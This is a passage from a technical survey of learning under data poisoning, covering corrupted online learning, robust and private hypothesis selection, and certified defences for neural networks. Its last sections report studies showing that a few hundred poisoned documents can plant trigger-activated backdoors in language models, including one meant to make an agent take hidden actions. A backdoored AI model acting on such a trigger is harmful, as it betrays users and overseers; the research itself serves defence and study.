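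Low regret requires only that one additional round rarely changes the learner's choice. A targeted adversary changes ηn rounds before a single prediction, and their effects on the log-odds can add up. At Hedge's usual step size for a million messages, ε is less than 0.01 for one round, but 1,000 altered rounds can shift the log-odds by almost 15.

### Random losses with a clear favourite

Amir and colleagues study how much better Hedge can do when the true losses are random and one hypothesis has an expected loss at least Δ lower than every other. The learner incurs the true losses but sees losses that an adversary has changed by a total of C. Without corruption, the best possible regret is of order (log m)/Δ, regardless of the number of rounds.

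If the learner knows Δ, it can use the fixed step size a = Δ/2. A standard refinement of Hedge's bound replaces aT/8 with a times the sum, over rounds, of the average squared difference between the loss of the drawn hypothesis and the loss of the best one. Such a squared difference is at most 1. For every hypothesis except the best, it is therefore at most 1/Δ times that hypothesis's average disadvantage, so the whole sum is at most regret/Δ. Adding 2C for the corruption gives

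regret ≤ (log m)/a + 2C + (a/Δ) × regret,

and with a = Δ/2 this becomes

regret ≤ 4(log m)/Δ + 4C.

For 1,024 filters, a lead of 5 percentage points and 1,000 false reports, the bound is about 4,550 mistakes for any T. At a million messages the general bound is lower, at 3,862, but it keeps growing with T even if the number of false reports does not. A term of order C is unavoidable because, even with two hypotheses, the adversary can hide all differences between them for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess.

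Amir and colleagues prove in their main theorem that Hedge with step size √(log m / s) in round s achieves the same order without knowing Δ or C. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, had already shown that decreasing steps have this advantage on clean random losses. With the fixed step of 0.0074 chosen for a million rounds, Hedge needs about 18,600 rounds before a filter with a 5-point lead outweighs the other 1,023 together. With decreasing steps, which start large, it needs about 2,800.

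The effect of corruption also depends on how the learner applies decreasing step sizes. Follow-the-regularised-leader multiplies the total loss by the current step size, whereas online mirror descent multiplies each loss by the step size of the round in which it arrived. The two methods are identical when the step size is constant. When it decreases, mirror descent permanently gives early rounds, including any that the adversary corrupted, more weight than later ones.

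Suppose there are two filters, the better one makes fewer mistakes by Δ = 0.1 per round, and the adversary makes it wrong and the other right in each of the first 1,000 rounds. Under follow-the-regularised-leader, the better filter makes up those 1,000 mistakes at 0.1 per round and draws level after about 11,000 rounds. Mirror descent gives later rounds less and less weight, so the better filter needs about 121,000 rounds. At a loss of 0.1 per round, that is roughly 1,100 extra mistakes for follow-the-regularised-leader and 12,100 for mirror descent. Amir and colleagues prove that mirror descent's regret can be of order C/Δ, and they found the same gap in simulations with two hypotheses, although mirror descent did slightly better when there was no corruption. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) fixes this weakness by adding a stabilising step that makes mirror descent coincide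 with follow-the-regularised-leader in this setting.

In a large sample, a lead of more than 2η protects even ERM from targeted attacks. Results that assume a clear lead therefore do not cover the near ties that make targeted poisoning effective.

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, measures regret on the corrupted losses instead. This is the right measure if the adversary changes what the hypotheses actually predict, and not only the reports the learner receives. The optimal regret is then of order

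(log m)/Δ + √(C (log m)/Δ).

Here log m multiplies C, but under a square root, and the second term is at most the average of C and (log m)/Δ. The two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, so Ito's upper bound also implies the bound of Amir and colleagues.

### When the learner sees only its own result

Later work has proved regret bounds with an additive corruption term for harder problems. In online inverse optimisation, a learner infers a person's values from their choices. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) proves a regret of order d + C, where d is the number of features that describe a choice and C measures how far the observed choices depart from the person's own values. The learner needs an upper bound on C to set its step size, and it is an open question whether this requirement can be removed. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse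 Linear Optimization* (2026) does not require C in advance, but its bound depends on the number of corrupted rounds instead of the size of the corruption, and it covers a narrower set of problems.

An adversary can do more damage when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Suppose a website shows each visitor one of K advertisements and learns only whether the visitor clicked on it. To estimate each advertisement's click rate without bias, standard algorithms divide each observed click by the probability of showing that advertisement. If the probability was 1 per cent, one click counts as 100. An adversary who sees which advertisement appeared can save its false clicks for rounds when a rarely shown one appears.

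Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, designed an algorithm that limits this amplification when d features describe each advertisement and the expected reward is linear in them. It has to know the corruption budget C. Its regret is of order

√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithmic factors. The number of advertisements still does not multiply C, but the number of features does, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this. If the adversary must commit to its corruption before the learner draws an advertisement, an earlier algorithm reduces the factor from d to √d, with corruption measured by the largest change to any advertisement in each round.

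## Choosing a probability distribution from a finite list

Every candidate so far has been a rule that labels messages. A company may also want to describe its mail as a whole, for example to decide how many people should process invoices. The candidates are then probability distributions, and statisticians call the problem hypothesis selection. The learner has a list of m known distributions and a sample of n unlabelled messages from an unknown distribution D. It should return a distribution close to D in total variation distance, although D need not be on the list. OPT denotes the total variation distance from D to the nearest candidate.

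*Private Hypothesis Selection* (Bun, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes how such lists arise. An analyst may run several estimation methods that work under different conditions and then have to pick one of the results, or may replace an infinite family of distributions with a finite cover.

### Scheffé sets

Suppose there are four types of message and two candidates, Q1 and Q2. The table gives the percentage of each type. The company does not know the last column.

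| Type | Q1 | Q2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 30 | 11 | 30 |
| Newsletter | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| Invoice | 20 | 39 | 20 |
| Advertisement | 20 | 21 | 30 |

The Scheffé set of Q1 and Q2 contains the outcomes that are more probable under Q1 than under Q2, here personal messages and newsletters. The set has probability 60 per cent under Q1 and 40 per cent under Q2. This difference of 20 percentage points is the total variation distance between Q1 and Q2, because no other set has a larger difference. The Scheffé test computes the fraction of the sample that falls in the set and picks the candidate whose probability for the set is closer to that fraction. Here it picks Q1 if more than half of the sample is personal messages and newsletters.

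With four types, the company could estimate each probability by counting. But if an outcome is the full text of a message, almost every message in the sample is unique, and the counts are little help in estimating individual probabilities. *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues, 2025) points out that even estimating the distance from D to one given distribution then takes a sample nearly as large as the number of possible texts. The Scheffé test needs only one proportion, which a moderate sample estimates well.

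The test uses only the probability of the Scheffé set, so it can pick a much worse candidate. D gives this set a probability of exactly 50 per cent, so the test is equally likely to pick either candidate, however large the sample, even though Q1 is 10 points from D and Q2 is 28.

### The minimum-distance rule

For a longer list, the minimum-distance rule returns the candidate Q̂ with the smallest mismatch M(Q). To compute M(Q), we compare Q with each other candidate Q′ by taking the difference between Q's probability for the Scheffé set of Q and Q′ and the fraction of the sample in that set. M(Q) is the largest of these differences. Yannis Yatracos introduced this approach in 1985, and Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi developed it further.

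Let G be the largest difference, over all the Scheffé sets, between the fraction of the received sample in a set and the set's probability under D. Write TV for total variation distance and Q* for the candidate nearest to D. On any set, Q* and D differ by at most OPT, so M(Q*) ≤ OPT + G. On the Scheffé set of Q̂ and Q*, the two candidates differ by their full distance, and each is within its own mismatch of the observed fraction. Therefore

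TV(Q̂, Q*) ≤ M(Q̂) + M(Q*) ≤ 2M(Q*) ≤ 2 OPT + 2G,

TV(D, Q̂) ≤ TV(D, Q*) + TV(Q*, Q̂) ≤ 3 OPT + 2G.

Replacing a fraction η of the sample changes the observed fraction in any set by at most η. There are fewer than m²/2 Scheffé sets, so by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(D, Q̂) ≤ 3 OPT + 2η + 2a, where a = √( log(m²/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,024 candidates, 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the sampling term 2a is 5.8 percentage points. An adversary who alters 1 per cent of the messages adds at most 2 points. As with ERM, a longer list increases only the sampling term.

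No deterministic rule that must return a candidate can guarantee less than 2η, because if two candidates are 2η apart, the adversary can make the sample look the same whichever of them is D.

### Can a learner improve on the factor of three?

Aamand and colleagues proved that no learner restricted to the list can improve on the factor 3 with a sample whose size does not depend on the number of possible outcomes, correcting an error in an earlier proof. They also showed that the best factor a learner can reach by returning a mixture of candidates is 3 − 2/m for m candidates. This factor is 2 for two candidates but 2.998 for 1,024. In the example, the even mixture of Q1 and Q2 is 19 points from D.

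A learner that may return a distribution outside the list can reach a factor of 2. It looks for a distribution U that is no farther from any candidate than D is. Then U is within OPT of Q*, and Q* is within OPT of D, so U is within 2 OPT of D. Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026), in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection*, find such a distribution up to a small error α from a sample of order log m / α². They keep exponential weights over the m distance requirements and, in each round, shift weight towards those the current distribution violates. The algorithm's running time does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

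These guarantees assume clean samples, but they also cover a weak adversary. Suppose the adversary, without looking at the sample, replaces each message with probability η by a draw from some fixed distribution. The learner then has a clean sample from a source D' within η of D. A factor-2 guarantee for D' puts the chosen distribution within 2(OPT + η) + α of D', and therefore within 2 OPT + 3η + α of D. This argument does not cover an adversary who reads the whole sample first.

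### Tournaments

A simpler rule runs the Scheffé test on every pair of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. Devroye and Lugosi proved that its factor is 9. This follows from the bound for two candidates, where the winner's distance from D is at most three times the smaller of the two candidates' distances from D, plus 2G.

Let C be the overall winner. If C beat Q*, its distance from D is at most 3 OPT + 2G. If C lost to Q*, some third candidate C' must have beaten Q* and lost to C. Otherwise Q* would have beaten everyone C beat, and C as well, and would have had more wins. C' beat Q*, so its distance is at most 3 OPT + 2G. C beat C', so

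TV(D, C) ≤ 3(3 OPT + 2G) + 2G = 9 OPT + 8G.

The adversary contributes 8η to this bound, four times as much as under the minimum-distance rule. Tournaments are still useful because they can eliminate candidates that lose. One knockout method that Aamand and colleagues list has a factor of 9 and takes time proportional to m, whereas comparing all pairs takes time proportional to m².

### A robust choice that still jumps

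In the example, the minimum-distance rule in effect chooses between Q1 and Q2 by a majority vote of fair coin flips. As in the coin game, an adversary who can alter 100 of 10,000 messages gets the candidate it wants about 98 per cent of the time. It can therefore usually decide whether the company estimates the share of invoices at 20 or 39 per cent.

As with ERM, this does not contradict the guarantee, which allows an error of 3 × 10 + 2 = 32 points even before adding the sampling term.

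We can stabilise the choice with exponential weights, drawing candidate Q with probability proportional to exp(−t M(Q)). Replacing a fraction η of the sample changes every mismatch by at most η, so the earlier bounds apply with the mismatch in place of the training error. On a clean sample, the average distance from D is at most

3 OPT + 2a + (log m)/t,

and an adversary can change the average estimate of any share, such as the share of invoices, by at most tη/2. As before, t = √(2 log m / η) balances the two costs, which then add up to √(2η log m). For 1,024 candidates and a budget of 0.1 per cent, this is 11.8 points, compared with 0.2 points for the 2η that the adversary adds to the minimum-distance bound.

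For the two candidates in the example and a budget of 1 per cent, t is 11.8. If exactly half the sample lies in the Scheffé set, the learner draws each candidate half the time. By altering 100 messages, the adversary can raise the probability of Q2 to 56 per cent, which moves the average estimate for invoices from 29.5 to 30.6 per cent. But the learner now makes mistakes even when the choice should be easy. If D is Q1, it still draws Q2 about 9 per cent of the time, which gives an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

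### Private hypothesis selection

Differential privacy also requires that a few examples have little effect on the choice. The obvious method adds random noise to the result of every Scheffé test. But all the tests use the same sample, so one example can affect every result. Hiding its effect requires the noise in each test to grow with the number of tests, which is about m²/2. Bun and colleagues show that the required sample size then includes a term of order m² log m / (αε), where α is the accuracy and ε the privacy parameter.

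Their own method avoids this by giving each candidate a single score, the number of messages that would have to change before it lost a contest against some other candidate. Contests between candidates that are close together count as draws. Changing one message changes any score by at most 1, so the exponential mechanism can draw a candidate with high scores favoured. If some candidate is within α of D, the method returns one within (3 + ζ)α with probability at least 1 − β when

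n ≥ 8 log(4m/β) / (ζ²α²) + 8 log(2m/β) / (ζαε),

where ζ > 0 is a constant of the analyst's choice. For 1,024 candidates, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and ζ = ε = 1, the first term is about 34,000 messages and the second, which pays for privacy, about 1,600. At this sample size, the best candidate would usually need more than 440 altered messages to lose a contest, and the draw requires a lead of only about 20.

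This method requires α in advance, and a version that tries several values has a factor above 54. Aden-Ali, Ashtiani and Kamath (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Privately Learning Unbounded High-Dimensional Gaussians*, removed both drawbacks by making the minimum-distance rule private. This works because a draw from the exponential weights above with t = εn/2 is ε-differentially private, and with probability at least 1 − β its mismatch exceeds the minimum by at most 2 log(m/β)/(εn). A sample of order log m / α² + log m / (αε) is therefore enough for a distance of 3 OPT + α.

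All these methods were slow because the mechanism needs a score for each of the m candidates, and scoring one means comparing it with every other. A list of a million candidates has about 500 billion pairs. Faster non-private algorithms check only a few Scheffé sets and use the early results to decide which to check next. This makes privacy hard to prove, since one changed message can affect an early result and, through it, all the later ones.

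Aliakbarpour, Shi and colleagues (2025) overcame this in *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* by making each stage of such an algorithm private separately. Their algorithm runs in time proportional to m, up to logarithmic factors, and keeps the factor 3. The table omits constants and treats the failure probability β as fixed.

| Private method | Factor | Sample size | Running time |
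|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every test, Bun and colleagues | 9 | log m / α² + m² log m / (αε) | m²n |
| Minimum distance, Aden-Ali and colleagues | 3 | log m / α² + log m / (αε) | m²n |
| Private stages, Aliakbarpour and colleagues | 3 | log³ m / (α²ε) | mn/α, up to logarithms |

Reducing the faster method's failure probability β from 10 to 1 per cent multiplies its sample size by more than 100. The usual remedy, running an algorithm several times and keeping the best result, increases the factor from 3 to 9, because picking the best of several distributions is a second round of hypothesis selection. *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) solves this problem for the non-private case. Zou's algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate and uses the weighted median of the candidates' densities as a reference. It raises the weights of candidates that appear to lie on the same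 side of the reference as D, and returns the candidate that was closest to the references on average. Its factor is 3, and its running time is of order m log(m/β)/α². Whether a private algorithm can match this with the smaller sample of Aden-Ali and colleagues seems to be open.

A stricter form, local privacy, requires each person to randomise their own data before sending it. The sample then has to grow in proportion to m instead of log m. *Sample-Optimal Locally Private Hypothesis Selection and the Provable Benefits of Interactivity* (Pour, Ashtiani and Asoodeh, 2023) reaches this minimum with a knockout tournament of about log log m rounds, followed by a minimum-distance rule, for an overall factor of 9. *Query-Efficient Locally Private Hypothesis Selection via the Scheffe Graph* (2025) relaxes the minimum-distance rule so that a smaller family of sets can replace the Scheffé sets of all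 pairs.

### Turning a robust rule into a private one

Counting the messages that must change is also useful outside contests between distributions. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently showed how to make any robust estimator private using this count.

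A deterministic rule f has a private version that draws each possible output v with probability proportional to exp(−ε × score / 2), where the score of v is the smallest number of examples one must replace to make f return v. The output of f on the actual sample has score 0. If f returns the median message length, the score of another length is roughly the number of messages whose lengths lie between it and the median. Replacing one example changes each score by at most 1, so the draw is ε-differentially private.

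For a finite list, the earlier bound on how often exponential weights picks a poor candidate applies directly. The chance of drawing an output with a score of K or more is at most m exp(−εK/2), which equals β when

K = (2/ε) log(m/β).

With probability at least 1 − β, the draw is an output that f would have returned after fewer than K replacements. If f is accurate despite K replacements, so is the private version. For 1,024 possible outputs, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, K is about 20. With 10,000 messages, applying this general method to the minimum-distance rule adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the error bound. Exponential weights on the mismatch, a method designed for this problem, add only half as much.

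When the output is a vector of d numbers, Asi and colleagues need f to tolerate about

(2/ε) × ( d log(R/α + 1) + log(1/β) )

replacements, where R bounds the length of the vector and α is the error of f. The private version's error is at most 4α. For R/α = 1,000, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, f must tolerate 20 replacements if d = 1 and nearly 1,400 if d = 100. Without a bound R, this form of differential privacy is impossible, although a weaker form that permits a small probability of failure can do without it.

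The linear dependence on d is sometimes unnecessary. For estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with a small error in every coordinate, the general bound has a term of order d/(αε). Hopkins and colleagues reduced this to terms of order d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) and √d/(αε) by looking more closely at which outputs an adversary can reach.

The conversion can also be very slow, because finding a score may require searching through all possible altered samples. Hopkins and colleagues found polynomial-time versions for several problems, including learning Gaussian distributions. They replaced the exact score with one they could compute by convex optimisation. No known method preserves the speed of every robust estimator.

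### Turning a private rule into a robust one

The reverse direction needs no new algorithm, because a differentially private estimator is already robust. Suppose an ε-differentially private estimator has an error above α with probability at most β. By group privacy, this probability is at most e^(εk) β after k replacements, a bound that grows exponentially with k. With ε = 1 and β equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.2 per cent after ten replacements and exceeds 1 after 14, where it no longer guarantees anything. With the same ε and an adversary who can replace 100 messages, β would have to be below e^(−100) for the bound to be useful.

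Some private estimators do fail this rarely once the sample is fixed and only their own random draw can go wrong. Exponential weights on the mismatch with t = εn/2 is one of them. The chance that its mismatch exceeds the clean minimum by more than b is at most m exp(−εnb/2) on a clean sample, and at most

m exp(εηn − εnb/2)

after the attack. This becomes tiny once b is slightly larger than 2η. For 10,000 messages, 1,024 candidates, ε = 1 and a budget of 1 per cent, b = 2.2 points is enough for a failure probability of 5 per cent. In this case, the conversion recovers almost exactly the 2η of the minimum-distance rule.

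Asi and colleagues proved that, when estimating a single bounded number under mild conditions, the best possible error with privacy parameter ε is within a constant factor of the best possible error when an adversary may replace about (log n)/ε examples. The two errors are defined with somewhat different failure probabilities. In d dimensions, the correspondence can be off by a factor of about d.

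Robustness in these theorems means only that the estimate remains accurate. The estimate can still jump between nearly tied distributions, and privacy with ε = 1 is again too weak to prevent this. If exponential weights chooses between Q1 and Q2 with ε = 1, altering 100 of 10,000 messages can raise the probability of choosing Q2 from one half to almost exactly 1.

The conversion to privacy can also produce a stable choice, if ε is small enough. Replacing ηn examples changes the log-odds of any group of outputs by at most εηn, and hence its probability by at most εηn/4. To keep this change below s, we can set ε = 4s/(ηn). The original rule must then tolerate the replacement of a fraction

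K/n = η log(m/β) / (2s)

of the sample. For 1,024 candidates, η = 0.1 per cent, β = 0.05 and s = 10 points, this fraction is 5 per cent, about 50 times the adversary's actual budget. The minimum-distance rule loses twice this fraction in accuracy, so accuracy and stability together cost

s + η log(m/β)/s,

which is smallest at s = √(η log(m/β)). The total is then 2√(η log(m/β)), or about 20 points.

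## Guarantees measured on trained neural networks

Exponential weights requires a learner to assign a weight to every hypothesis, and a neural network has far too many possible parameter settings for that. To get guarantees for networks, researchers instead add noise during training, or train many networks on separate data and combine their predictions by vote. They then calculate how much tampering the result can withstand.

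### How far altered examples can lower an attacker's cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, describe an attacker's aim by a cost, a number that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. If the cost is never negative and the learner is ε-differentially private, altering k examples can divide the average cost by at most exp(kε):

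(average cost after the attack) ≥ exp(−kε) × (average cost before it).

The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all a ≥ 0, of the probability that it exceeds a. By group privacy, altering k examples can divide each of these probabilities, and therefore the integral, by at most exp(kε). When ε = 0.1, an attacker must therefore alter at least 7 examples to halve the average cost, and at least 47 to divide it by 100. When ε = 1, the bound does not rule out halving it by altering a single example.

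Ma and colleagues then attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. Their attack uses gradient descent to alter selected training examples. In one test with 317 training points and ε = 0.1, the attacker wanted the model to predict labels of the attacker's choosing on a set of test points, so a lower average logistic loss on those labels meant a more successful attack. Altering ten training points brought the loss to 0.49, and altering all 317 brought it to 0.32. Between these two poisoned samples, the bound would allow the loss to fall by a factor of about 60 trillion.

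The attacks still worked when the budget was large. On medical records of 310 patients, with ε = 0.1, altering between 20 and 100 records pushed the average loss on the label "normal" for a small group of abnormal cases below 0.69, the loss of a coin toss. On 1,598 wine samples, with ε = 1, altering 100 samples considerably raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. Attacks that altered 100 points did more damage as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

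Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap: their attack may not be the strongest possible, and the bound uses only the privacy property, not how the learner works. The second reason certainly matters here, because the learner penalises large parameters, which keeps its loss well above zero whatever the data. The experiments therefore do not show that privacy with a moderate ε protects against the best attack.

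### Certified accuracy from votes

Certificates avoid this uncertainty because they cover every attack up to a given size. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases for which the learner's prediction is correct and provably stays the same under a given number of changes to the training data.

The standard tests for Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's partition-and-vote method, are MNIST, with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST (about 0.8 per cent of the training data), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02 per cent).

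The difference comes from how much data each network needs. A vote can withstand 500 changes only if it has more than 1,000 voters. On CIFAR-10 that leaves fewer than 50 training images for each network, which is too few to learn ten categories well from scratch. Finite Aggregation, which Wenxiao Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, splits the data into smaller pieces and trains each network on several of them, so the training sets overlap. It raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, without lowering accuracy on clean data.

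Neither method's certificate depends on the number of possible networks. For a vote over blocks, the guarantee 19.6 η(log m + 1) gives a prediction, before training, of how often the voters will agree. A certificate uses the agreement the company observes after training, so it remains valid for networks even when the prediction is useless.

### Certifying private training

The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, it draws a small random batch of examples and computes each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would move the parameters. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds the gradients up, adds Gaussian noise and updates the parameters with the result. Gaussian noise cannot give pure ε-differential privacy, so the guarantee has a second parameter, δ. Changing one training example can raise the probability of any set of outcomes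 from p to at most e^ε p + δ.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) turns such guarantees into certificates. Suppose a share p1 of training runs would give a test image its most common label, and a share of at most p2 would give it any other. Rearranging the definition of privacy shows that after the attack the first share is at least

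e^(−ε) (p1 − δ).

This holds for every pair (ε, δ) that describes the effect of the attacker's whole budget, so one can use the pair that gives the highest value. The same argument gives an upper limit for the runner-up, and the label is safe if the first limit exceeds the second.

The list of the smallest δ for every ε is called a privacy profile. It gives stronger certificates than plain group privacy for the following reasons:

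1. Group privacy takes one pair (ε, δ) for a single changed example and applies it once for every change, as if the worst cases could all occur together.
2. A profile compares the clean data directly with data that differ in R examples. In DP-SGD, those R examples can shift the sum of the gradients by at most R times the limit.
3. Over thousands of training steps, a computer combines the full distributions of the noise, instead of adding up a worst case for each step.
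4. The method treats every mix of additions and removals separately, and then takes the least favourable one.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a noise level of 3 times the gradient limit and batches of about 128 images for eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps. The whole of training then behaves almost like one draw from a bell curve, and adding or removing an image shifts that curve by at most 0.048 standard deviations. If 99 per cent of training runs agree on a label, the curve has to move 2.33 standard deviations before the label loses its majority. The profile therefore certifies the label against 48 additions or removals. Plain group privacy certifies 25 using the (ε, δ) pair with the commonly used δ of 10^(−5), and about 40 using the best possible pair. The corruption budget counts replacements, each of which is one removal and one addition, so the profile covers a budget of 24,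 or 0.05 per cent of the data.

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, privacy profiles gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Shijie Liu and colleagues. That analysis wrongly assumed that R changed examples shift the summed gradients by no more than one changed example can, so its certificates were too strong. The 2026 experiments also compare privacy profiles with a corrected version of it.

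These certificates take a lot of computation, because p1 is a share of training runs and estimating it requires training many networks. Even if every network gives the same label, one must train about 300 to be 95 per cent confident that p1 is at least 99 per cent. The noise also makes each network less accurate.

Profiles can combine different defences too. In a backdoor attack, the adversary poisons the training data and also changes the test input, for example by adding a small pattern to an image. Partition voting limits the first kind of change, and random noise on the test image limits the second. If R of N voters may be corrupt and the noise alone has profile δ, the combination has profile

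R/N + (1 − R/N) δ.

With no noise and no change to the test image, this reduces to the usual certificate for a vote. With 100 voters, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, that certificate covers at most 49 changes.

### Bounding every parameter an attacker could reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for a single ordinary network. For each parameter, it keeps an interval containing every value the parameter could have reached under the allowed changes to the training data. It widens these intervals after each training step because the gradients of the genuine examples depend on uncertain parameters, and because some examples in the batch may be poisoned. After training, an image's label is safe if every network inside the intervals gives it that label.

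For example, suppose training limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1 for every parameter, the step size is 0.1, and ten examples in a batch of 1,000 may be false. Each false example can change the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so all ten can move a parameter by at most 0.1 × 20/1,000 = 0.002 in one step. In a batch of 100, they could move it by up to 0.02. Uncertainty from earlier steps adds to this, so the intervals can soon become too wide to prove anything.

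Computing the intervals usually adds less time than a second ordinary training run. But Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees. The method lets the adversary pick a different set of worst examples for each parameter, which no real adversary could do. An exact calculation avoids this but is computationally hard, and even partly relaxed versions are practical only for much smaller problems. The certificate also assumes that the data order, starting parameters and training settings stay fixed.

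Fixing the random numbers in this way makes the learner deterministic, and every deterministic learner fails on some coin. Such a certificate can only show that a particular prediction is far from such a failure.

Changing very few training labels can alter some predictions. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits the data and gives a test case the attacker's label. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to get one "0" classified as a "4". Across 15 datasets, the average number needed was as low as 3 per cent of the training labels. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they split the data into parts, solved each part exactly and added the results. The sum never exceeds the exact number, because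 any set of changes that works for the whole dataset also works for each part.

### Poisoned documents in language models

Language models learn from so much text that even 0.1 per cent of it is more than most attackers could write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half were all of the two smallest sizes and were trained on half or twice that amount. The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally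 otherwise.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Similarly, in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

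The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants to teach the model. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to make an AI agent take hidden actions. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but near the threshold it depended on the random numbers used in training.

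Later training can also remove much of the effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether backdoors survive full assistant training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked a backdoor for agents through several later stages of training. When 0.1 per cent of the original text was poisoned, the backdoor still appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 20 per cent of prompts. At 0.01 and 0.0005 per cent, it appeared on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. These runs used a single random seed, but they suggest that the 250 documents that caused gibberish would not be enough for every kind of backdoor.

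Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison that changes which of two companies a model favours. They estimated that about 0.13 per cent of documents in a web crawl could carry public comments past the usual filters into training data. A given share of poisoned data had roughly the same effect on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean data, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the largest ones.

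### Why a count can matter more than a fraction

The theory's bounds depend on η, which shrinks as the training data grow if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed. A backdoor can still succeed without contradicting any of these bounds. Suppose an adversary teaches a spam filter to let through every message containing a nonsense word that never appears in genuine mail. Even a large number of clean messages provides no evidence against this exception. If the filter is flexible enough to learn it, the adversary only needs enough examples to teach it. This is probably why the amount of clean data mattered so little in the experiments.

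The bounds on attacked error do not cover this case, because they average over test cases from D, the distribution of genuine mail. A message with the nonsense word has probability zero under D, so the filter's error on genuine mail can stay very low while the backdoor works every time.

Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the poisoned fraction η. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on increasing shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. This damage was roughly proportional to η^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

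Rare, extreme examples can lower the power a below 2, the value a simple argument gives. In that argument, poison moves the parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to η, and near a minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues show the effect of extreme examples in a regression problem where the chance of a value above u is u^(−q). The power is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful. For q = 4, dividing the poisoned fraction by 100 divides the damage by about 22 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second.

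Vote certificates cover backdoors that leave the test input unchanged after training, as well as any other input the company receives, with or without a trigger. Each certificate applies to one given input and counts alterations directly. But to withstand 250 altered documents, a vote needs at least 501 models, each trained on a separate share of the text. Splitting the largest experiment's 260 billion tokens this way leaves about 520 million per model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

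### The number of candidates in a neural network

In principle, a neural network is a choice from a finite list, because a computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits per parameter, a model with N parameters has m = 2^(16N) possible settings, so

log m = 16N × log 2 ≈ 11.1N.

Apart from the sampling term, the guarantee for exponential weights is 1.41√(η log m). The table gives √(η log m) for the spam filters and for three networks. The image network stores 32 bits per parameter. For the language models, η is the fraction of tokens that are poisoned.

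| Candidates | log m | Altered data | √(η log m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 spam filters | 6.9 | 0.1% of messages | 0.083 |
| Image network, 11 million parameters | 240 million | 1 of 50,000 images | 70 |
| Language model, 600 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 250 documents (0.0035%) | 483 |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | 144 billion | 250 documents (0.00016%) | 483 |

A bound of 70 or 483 guarantees nothing. The two language models have the same value because the number of parameters cancels. With 20 tokens per parameter, k altered tokens are a fraction k/(20N) of the data, and

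η log m ≈ (k/(20N)) × 11.1N ≈ 0.55k.

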